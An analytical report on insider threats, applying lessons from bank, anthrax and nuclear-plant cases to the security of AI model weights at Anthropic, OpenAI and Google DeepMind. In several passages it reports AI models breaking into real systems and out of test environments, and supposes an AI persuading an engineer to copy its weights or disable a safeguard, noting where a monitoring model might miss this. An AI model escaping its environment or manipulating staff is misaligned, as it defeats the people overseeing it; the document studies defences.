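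A two-person rule can fail if someone threatens both people. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves disguised as policemen went to two managers' homes, took their families hostage and made both men help. The thieves left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

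Requiring a second signature protects less against threats of violence than against blackmail, because a secret may give a blackmailer power over only one signer, while kidnappers can threaten both signers' families. Choosing the second signer at random and at the last minute would help, because kidnappers wouldn't know whose family to seize.

Two insiders can also share a grievance. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi's government attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, two of her Sikh bodyguards conspired to kill her. One was a personal favourite who had guarded her for years. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes. But in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated such a group as a highly credible threat.

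### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The letters were written to look like the work of Islamist terrorists, but the FBI eventually suspected Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher who had worked at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland since 1980. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court heard the case. The FBI closed it in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

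The scientific case against Ivins rested on a flask of spores that he looked after. Geneticists found several unusual variants in both the flask and the spores from the letters. Door records showed that he had spent long evenings alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. Other scientists also had access to spores from the flask, but the FBI said it had ruled them out.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. They found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same variants might have arisen separately in another culture. They concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. They didn't assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

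If the FBI is right, Ivins wasn't working for anybody. Bunn and Sagan accept him as the most likely culprit and think he mainly wanted to renew public concern about anthrax. That would have brought money and attention to his field, and perhaps to a vaccine he had helped develop. They doubt he meant to kill anyone, since he could have killed many more people if he had tried. A check for links to terrorists would have missed him, as it would miss an AI researcher who copies a model's weights because he thinks the world needs them.

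A more thorough check might have caught him. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, with a judge's permission to read his medical records, reported that his history of mental illness should have kept him from getting a security clearance. But the panel knew what the FBI believed he had done, and such knowledge makes old warning signs look clearer. Many people with similar histories never harm anyone, and a rule that excluded them all would discourage scientists from seeking treatment.

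It is less certain that a second person would have stopped Ivins. Growing anthrax spores was part of his job, so a colleague in the room might have seen nothing unusual, though Ivins would have had to explain why he needed a colleague there so late at night.

### The rules for dangerous germs

After the attacks, Congress required a federal check on anyone who works with the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The FBI searches its databases for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or commitment to a mental institution. The health or agriculture department then decides whether to grant access for up to three years. The check is quick and fairly objective, but it wouldn't reveal ordinary psychiatric treatment, a grudge or a new friend offering money.

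The case against Ivins led officials to ask whether laboratories needed reliability programmes closer to those at nuclear sites. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on the misuse of biology, recommended against a formal national programme. It found little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous insiders, and worried that the burden would drive good scientists away from important research. It preferred strengthening existing checks and encouraging scientists to take responsibility for one another's conduct.

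The government ended up somewhere in between. Rules issued in 2012, and amended since, set extra requirements for work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories must assess whether people are suitable before they work with these agents, and must keep assessing them afterwards. They must also give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or others, and must limit who may enter outside normal hours. Laboratories have considerable freedom in how they assess people, so one may rely on a manager's judgement while another uses interviews and drug tests.

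These rules don't require two people in the room, and the arguments for and against requiring them are closely balanced. A second person can help in an accident and makes it harder to steal a sample unseen. But that also exposes another person to the germ, and someone in a protective suit can't easily see what a colleague is doing. A small laboratory may also have to train extra people. Suppose it doubles its staff from ten to twenty, each with a 1% chance of being recruited. The chance that at least one is recruited rises from 9.6% to 18%, but if a theft takes two people, the recruiter needs at least two recruits, and the chance of that is only 1.7%. If one person can still take a drop of liquid unnoticed, the extra staff increase the risk. A camera adds nobody to the access list, but someone has to watch the recording and understand it.

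### An open valve at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, the reactor at Doel 4 in northern Belgium shut down automatically after someone opened a valve by hand and drained the oil that lubricated the steam turbine. The valve lets staff send the oil to an emergency reservoir during a fire, but nobody had given an order to open it, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* says that about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes.

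The damage was outside the nuclear part of the plant, but it was expensive. AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014) reports that the 1,700-tonne turbine needed repairs in Germany costing 30 million euros. The reactor restarted on 19 December. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) estimated that the operator, Electrabel, could lose 40 million euros a month. At that rate, it would have lost about 180 million over the four and a half months.

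Electrabel said that no outsider had got into the plant, but wouldn't say whether an employee was responsible. *Scenarios of insider threats to Japan's nuclear facilities and materials* (2017) calls the saboteur an unidentified insider. Investigators considered terrorism, but their enquiry ended after seven years without a conclusion. Electrabel says in *Doel 4* that it regrets that nobody could identify the person responsible.

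Belgium's nuclear regulator responded mainly by limiting what one person could do unseen. World Nuclear News' *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward* describes an immediate "four eyes principle", which allowed operators to enter certain areas only in pairs. The regulator then ordered many more cameras and changes to the badge system at all of Belgium's nuclear power plants, along with extra checks that safety equipment was set correctly.

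If staff had worked in pairs, the saboteur would have had to recruit a partner, deceive one or find a moment alone. Investigators might at least have been able to use cameras and badges to tell who was there. These measures might not have saved the turbine, and locking the valve could be dangerous because staff may need it in a fire. Access rules have to leave emergency controls usable, so the plant depends more on noticing misuse quickly.

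### Testing Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. They wrote before the sabotage at Doel 4. The table compares their lessons with both cases, assuming that the FBI was right about Ivins.

| Lesson | Ivins | Doel 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't assume it can't happen in your organisation | Fits, since he was a senior scientist at an Army institute | Fits, since no outsider had got in |
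| Don't expect background checks to solve the problem | Fits, since he kept his access for decades | Unknown |
| Don't assume that people will act on warning signs | Fits, given his psychiatric history | Unknown |
| Don't rule out conspiracies | Not tested, since he acted alone | Unknown |
| Don't rely on one safeguard | Fits, since he could work alone once inside | Fits, since opening one valve wrecked the turbine |
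| Don't ignore workplace culture and grievances | Partly fits, since he worried about his research | Unknown |
| Don't forget that insiders know the security measures | Fits, since he knew how the laboratory worked | Probably fits, since the saboteur chose an effective target |
| Don't assume that staff follow security rules | Fits, since he tested and cleaned areas for spores without permission | Unknown |
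| Don't worry only about malicious insiders | Fits, if he didn't mean to kill | Unknown |
| Don't neglect plans to limit the damage | Not clearly tested | Fits, since the reactor shut down safely but repairs took months |

The Doel 4 case can't be used to test most of the lessons about people, because nobody knows who carried out the sabotage or why. The Ivins case fits most of them, but this is weak confirmation because Bunn and Sagan drew the lessons partly from that case. No recruiter is known in either case, so neither shows how well staff resist recruitment.

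Some of the guide's other examples show how reporting can fail. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, before his arrest in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required staff to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. The guide also cites a study in which 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had already worried colleagues or supervisors. This is weaker evidence for monitoring than it sounds, because the study covered only saboteurs and can't show how many harmless employees caused the same worry.

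Physical barriers can also fail because of false alarms. At one Russian institute, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off, so an insider could have planned a theft for a Thursday. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium. Guards had grown so used to false alarms that they didn't check the real ones. Sites have to keep testing their barriers after installing them.

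### Measuring protection against rare events

Suppose a hundred sites each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious insider attack every year. The expected number of attacks is one per decade, and there is a 37% chance that a decade passes without any. If a reliability programme halves the risk, the chance of a decade without an attack rises to 61%. Because such decades are common even without the programme, officials could easily credit it for what was luck.

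The IAEA says that preventive measures, such as vetting and limiting access, are hard to evaluate quantitatively, but that sites can often measure how likely they are to detect a theft and how fast they respond. Tests can show that detection is weaker than expected. Bunn and Sagan describe one in which researchers defeated all 120 kinds of tamper-proof seal they tried, taking about five minutes per seal on average, without being detected by the usual inspections.

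Such tests have to be run honestly. For years, the company guarding Y-12 told its staff up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards received outstanding scores, and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. A laboratory that pays managers for good results in a planted-request test could tempt them to cheat in the same way.

Vetting has no equivalent test, because nobody can safely offer a reactor operator a real bribe. Its supporters have to rely on plausible arguments and individual cases.

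### From uranium to model weights

Uranium is easier to guard than model weights. It is radioactive, so detectors at the door may pick it up, and stealing a kilogram leaves the store a kilogram short. Model weights have neither property. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Model weights are more like germs than like nuclear material. A scientist can grow a large batch from a sample too small to see, and counting the tubes in a freezer won't reveal that someone took it. Laboratories therefore have to control who can take a sample, just as AI companies have to control who can copy weights. But a company can restrict access more tightly than a germ laboratory can, because an AI researcher can often run a model without getting access to the file, while a biologist usually has to handle a germ to study it.

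The physical two-person rule is harder to apply to computers. Two people at a vault can watch each other's hands, but someone sitting beside an administrator may not know what a line of code does. The IAEA warns that escorts don't protect computers well enough, because people can reach them remotely. An insider with the right login could also damage several separate systems at once, and locks and fences would not slow him. For computers, the IAEA places more emphasis on preventing, detecting and responding to misuse.

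Daily access is a further difficulty, though nuclear plants face it too. The 31-day review removes access only from people who no longer need it, so operators can still enter the control room every shift. An AI company could likewise remove model access from engineers who have moved to another project, but not from researchers who work on improving the model every day. Those researchers would need narrower tools, and the company would have to accept some risk from whatever those tools allow.

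The annual interviews and drug tests at nuclear sites may find an operator who is ill, in debt or drinking heavily. But like other vetting, they would probably miss a healthy, conscientious engineer whom an AI system has convinced that a safeguard is wrong.

An AI company could easily adopt one rule of the Human Reliability Program. Before the Department of Energy adds a new kind of job to the programme, a manager has to ask whether tighter controls on the work would make that unnecessary. If so, and if those controls are practical, the department uses them instead. A company that followed this rule would first remove engineers' access to the model weights, then require yearly psychological interviews only for the few people whose jobs still let them do great harm.

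## What AI developers do now

The leading AI companies use both strategies. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its model weights, and OpenAI warns its staff that a friendly stranger at a playground may be a spy. Most of what the public knows about these measures comes from the companies. Outsiders have checked only parts of it, and their findings are often less favorable than the companies' accounts.

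### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a scale for comparing how well companies protect their weights. It defines each level by the attackers a company could probably stop. The definitions below follow the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The time estimates come from Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND.

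| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Time needed to reach it (2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | – |
| 2 | Most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target | – |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | About one year |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations | Two to three years |
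| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those organisations | At least five years, with government help |

A company that started in early 2026 would therefore reach level 3 in 2027 and level 5 in 2031 at the earliest. The estimates also imply that a typical AI company could not yet count on stopping an insider. The commercial interests described earlier extend to the government partnerships that the level 5 estimate supports.

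RAND's report prioritized reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems. Level 5 would require much more, including buildings cut off from outside networks and help from government counterintelligence. Gekker and colleagues also want the standard for that level to include comprehensive checks on staff.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, is more ambitious about timing. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The group wants companies to do the slow preparation early, so that they could adopt the full level within six months of deciding to. That would postpone much of the slowdown level 5 causes, but a company that waited for clear evidence of a recruitment campaign before switching would be exposed for those six months.

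In Gekker and colleagues' paper, experts leaned towards limiting access. Their top ten priorities included protecting weights inside secure hardware while a model runs (fourth) and building a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights (eighth). None of the ten was aimed at staff. But only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the options, and nobody asked them to choose between the two strategies.

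### The people Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists its main protections for model weights. According to Anthropic, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make copying files of several terabytes slower and easier to notice. People with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and only approved devices managed by the company can connect to systems containing weights. Anthropic had already described two-party authorization, the requirement for a second person's approval, in May 2025.

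These controls are part of ASL-3, a standard Anthropic applies to its more capable models. The standard doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can ask for temporary access. All twenty people on the access list in the earlier examples would meet this definition, even if they were naive and had no training as spies.

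The approval rule should still hinder such a person, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences as a whole would stop one. It says that this would take more investment than it has made so far. ASL-3 also excludes state-sponsored programmes that recruit insiders. It is therefore meant to give less protection against insiders than RAND's level 3, despite the similar name.

For public safety reasons, Anthropic redacted part of its description of the approval rule. The published part doesn't show how many employees may approve a request or whether the person asking can choose among them. These details matter because a two-person rule gives little protection when many employees can approve requests.

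Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed required controls, an approach the company came to regard as too rigid. The version in force since 8 July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on regular risk reports and has a procedure for outside review. The change lets the company replace a weak control quickly but gives outsiders fewer specific requirements to hold it to. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not.

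Anthropic also uses a supervising model to monitor its coding assistant. As of February, this model checked at least 10% of the code edits the assistant made and the commands it ran for most employees. In one test, the supervising model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. This monitoring is meant to detect harmful actions, so it might miss a model that talked an engineer into copying a file for it, because that model might never issue a suspicious command.

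Anthropic acknowledges that routine approval achieves little. Most employees accept the assistant's code changes automatically. Anthropic thinks that even when they do review commands, they would miss a harmful one with a simple disguise, because they so rarely find anything wrong.

### Anthropic's emergency effort

In April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the fullest account. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

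Anthropic reported that it had cut the number of people and programs with standing (non-expiring) access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, but it didn't publish the number of accounts before or after. The NSA also reported a reduction in privileged users, but auditors later found that the number had risen.

Anthropic wrote the post after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company says its internal security didn't contribute to the break-ins, because the models were running in another company's test environment. In a letter on Rep. Casar's website, members of the US Congress point out that the first break-in went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No employee was to blame for the break-ins, but a company that took about three months to notice one might also be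 slow to notice misconduct by an engineer.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure, which did involve insiders. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it the day it found out and contained the problem within 90 minutes, but it found out only through a tip from outside the company.

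The contractors used the models but didn't take the weights, and nobody is known to have recruited them. Still, the case suggests that a company should count contractors among the people a recruiter could approach. It also shows that a report can be valuable even when it comes from a stranger.

### Shared code at OpenAI

OpenAI describes a similar mix of measures in more general terms. In December 2025, it listed access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. By August 2026, it was using AI to search its own systems for excessive permissions and to sort almost all initial security alerts, with people still making the most important decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

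Current and former staff have described looser controls. In a Reuters story published by NDTV in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository. This led to the wide access mentioned earlier and exposed even sensitive projects to people who weren't working on them. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack.

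Some OpenAI employees raised concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke in and took details of the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, but that doesn't justify letting the whole company read them.

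OpenAI replied to Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments. It said that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all of its code. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five sources confirmed this.

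Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may guard its weights closely while letting staff see many of its ideas. A recruited insider would then have little chance of stealing a finished model but could still help a competitor build one.

Shared code is also more dangerous than it used to be. The repository's density and complexity may have put off some attackers, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. So an employee can become able to do more damage with the same permissions.

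One outside test supports the staff's concerns. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. The researchers didn't have to recruit anyone, but a recruiter would benefit from the same weakness, because one ordinary account gave access to so much.

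In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, leads the wider security effort. He may be able to take engineers off other projects more easily than a security manager could, but he also has products to deliver.

In early November, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "security sprint". The statement, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, also offers up to $172,000 for exceptional reports of security flaws. Such rewards can expose a flaw that would have helped a recruited insider, but they are unlikely to reveal an employee who has taken a bribe.

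### Google DeepMind and the outside graders

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

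The policies often leave the important decisions open. Companies write that they "may consider" a step, and often don't make clear who has the final say. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A recruiter who had won over a chief executive would meet less resistance at a company with neither such an executive nor internal audit.

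Google DeepMind ties the security levels in its policy to RAND's, according to the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote. This makes its goals easier to compare with those of other companies. The Google DeepMind researchers' proposal to limit access to weights, described earlier, isn't a company promise, and it doesn't show how many Google employees can copy a model today.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grades measure whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. The grades also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy and cover every kind of serious AI risk, so Anthropic's score of 34% is weak evidence of how well it would withstand attempts to recruit insiders.

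### Teaching staff to recognise spies

OpenAI uses stories to train its employees. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Mint describes one in which a spy with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about the employee's work. Other sessions cover people who offer money, listen in cafés or attempt seduction. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

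In one story, spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he turned her away, they sent a redhead, then a young man. The story illustrates why staff should report an approach as well as refuse it.

Some of the advice does more to limit access than to make people harder to recruit. OpenAI tells employees to use screen filters on public transport and to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. Wiping a whiteboard keeps its contents from the cleaner whether or not the cleaner has taken a bribe.

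The training resembles the forewarnings that worked in some of the trials described earlier, and OpenAI repeats it often, which may keep people from forgetting it. But none of the companies has published a measure of its effect. All the scenarios in the Journal's article involve human spies, so an engineer who has learned to distrust strangers at the playground may not think to apply the lesson to the AI assistant that helps her write code.

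### Three criminal cases

OpenAI was already giving this training when, according to prosecutors, one of its engineers bugged a conference room. On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer in the case described earlier. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that the only charge is illegal recording.

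Nobody has established that anyone recruited Alfozan to make recordings, so his arrest isn't evidence that the training failed. If the allegation is true, however, it shows that rules protecting files don't protect what people say in meetings. Companies also need to make sure that internal AI tools, like the one he allegedly used to look up executives' trips, don't give employees documents they have no work reason to read.

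In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found the former Google engineer mentioned earlier guilty of taking the company's AI secrets for China's benefit, according to the Reuters story in NDTV. A limit on outgoing data designed for model weights would hardly have slowed him, because documents are much smaller than weights. To stop him, Google would have had to restrict who could open the documents, or notice that he was collecting them.

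An older case at Twitter is a clearer example of recruitment than either of these. In 2022, a jury found a former employee, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he was paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about users associated with critics of the kingdom. A course on recognising spies wouldn't have stopped him, because he knew what he was being paid for, but a rule that he could open a user's private data only to deal with that user's request might have stopped him.

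Three cases in several years are too few to show how common recruitment is. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but he gave no evidence for the number.

### What security costs in a race

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees told executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The models later broke out of their test environments.

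How much a company slows down depends on what it protects. If twenty people each ask for access to the weights five times a week, and an approver spends fifteen minutes on every request, approvals take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. If the company also restricts code and research notes, and each of its thousand employees loses half an hour a day asking for things they used to be able to look up, that takes another 500 hours a day, or more than sixty full-time jobs. By comparison, an hour of spy-awareness training for all thousand would take about half of one person's working year.

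A company in a race has good reason to train its staff and guard its model weights, and to put off restricting access to everything else. OpenAI's stated position looks similar. This approach leaves the company's ideas exposed, and they may be worth nearly as much to a competitor as the weights.

Emergency work also takes a lot of staff time. If each of the 150 engineers at Anthropic spent twelve weeks on the effort, it took about 35 person-years, not counting the researchers who also took turns. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, but restricting access to a system usually takes less work while it is being built than after hundreds of people depend on it.

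Weak security can also delay a company's work. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks. If stricter access rules slowed all research by 2%, a company would lose about one week a year. The rules would make up for that loss if they prevented one two-week pause every two years. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the rules, because the pauses stopped only part of the companies' work. The incidents involved AI agents rather than recruited employees, but narrower permissions would help against both.

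It is harder to estimate how much talent a company would lose by limiting what each employee can see. AI research grew out of universities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep an open culture because it attracts researchers and may lead to breakthroughs. A scientist who can't find out what the next team is doing may repeat its mistakes or move to a more open competitor. But people in this field change jobs often, and those who have seen less can take less with them. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that departing employees took confidential files.

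Restricting information also makes it harder for staff to notice that something is wrong. The two OpenAI employees could warn executives only because they knew how the company was running its tests. In a company that shared less information between teams, fewer people would have known this.

Training takes little time but can make staff trust each other less. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and some officials in the Trump administration have called employing Chinese nationals a security weakness. Staff who have just heard that foreign governments are trying to recruit them may become suspicious of a colleague from one of those countries. The company can reduce this risk by choosing examples that could happen to anybody, such as the playground story.

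Gekker and colleagues argue that competition alone won't produce enough security, because each extra layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to the public. They suggest that governments share the expense or set the same minimum for every company. A common minimum would help most with restrictions on code and research, because a company that adopts them alone risks falling behind. It would matter much less for requiring approval to access weights, which is cheap enough for any company to adopt alone.

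### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic and OpenAI have described their security without giving the most useful figure, the number of people who can reach the weights of each company's best model. The companies themselves might find it hard to count these people. Anthropic's models also run on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its insiders may include technicians who work for those firms and have physical access to the machines.

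The table compares some of the companies' statements with what others have been able to learn.

| What the company states | What else is known |
|---|---|
| Anthropic requires a second employee's approval for access to weights | Anthropic redacted part of the description |
| Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access | It gave no figures |
| OpenAI keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories | Hacktron says its researchers got into the shared repository, but doesn't claim to have reached the weights |
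| OpenAI has an insider-risk programme | The security team found the recorder, though someone had probably been making recordings for weeks |
| OpenAI trains its staff to recognise spies | People familiar with the sessions confirm it, but the effect is unknown |

Outsiders also cannot judge the companies' security by their record of thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That might mean the defences work, that nobody has tried hard enough, or that a thief copied a model without leaving a trace. According to the report, some developers have made no public security commitments.

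*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should disclose about insiders. This includes roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, how the company vets people in high-risk jobs, and how many it flagged as possible risks. The disclosures also cover both strategies, since companies should report whether sensitive operations need several people's approval and whether staff get training against manipulation and coercion.

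They want companies to give most of this to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use the details. That is a good reason to keep secret how the software picks an approver or which alarms a company has switched on, but a weaker reason to hide roughly how many people can copy the weights. If a company said that fewer than fifty people could, a recruiter would learn very little about whom to approach, and the public could see whether the number was growing.

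California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using the models internally. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the state sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company could therefore comply while giving far more people access to its model weights than need it for their work.

A regulator that received the figures would also have to check them on site, as the auditors did at the NSA.
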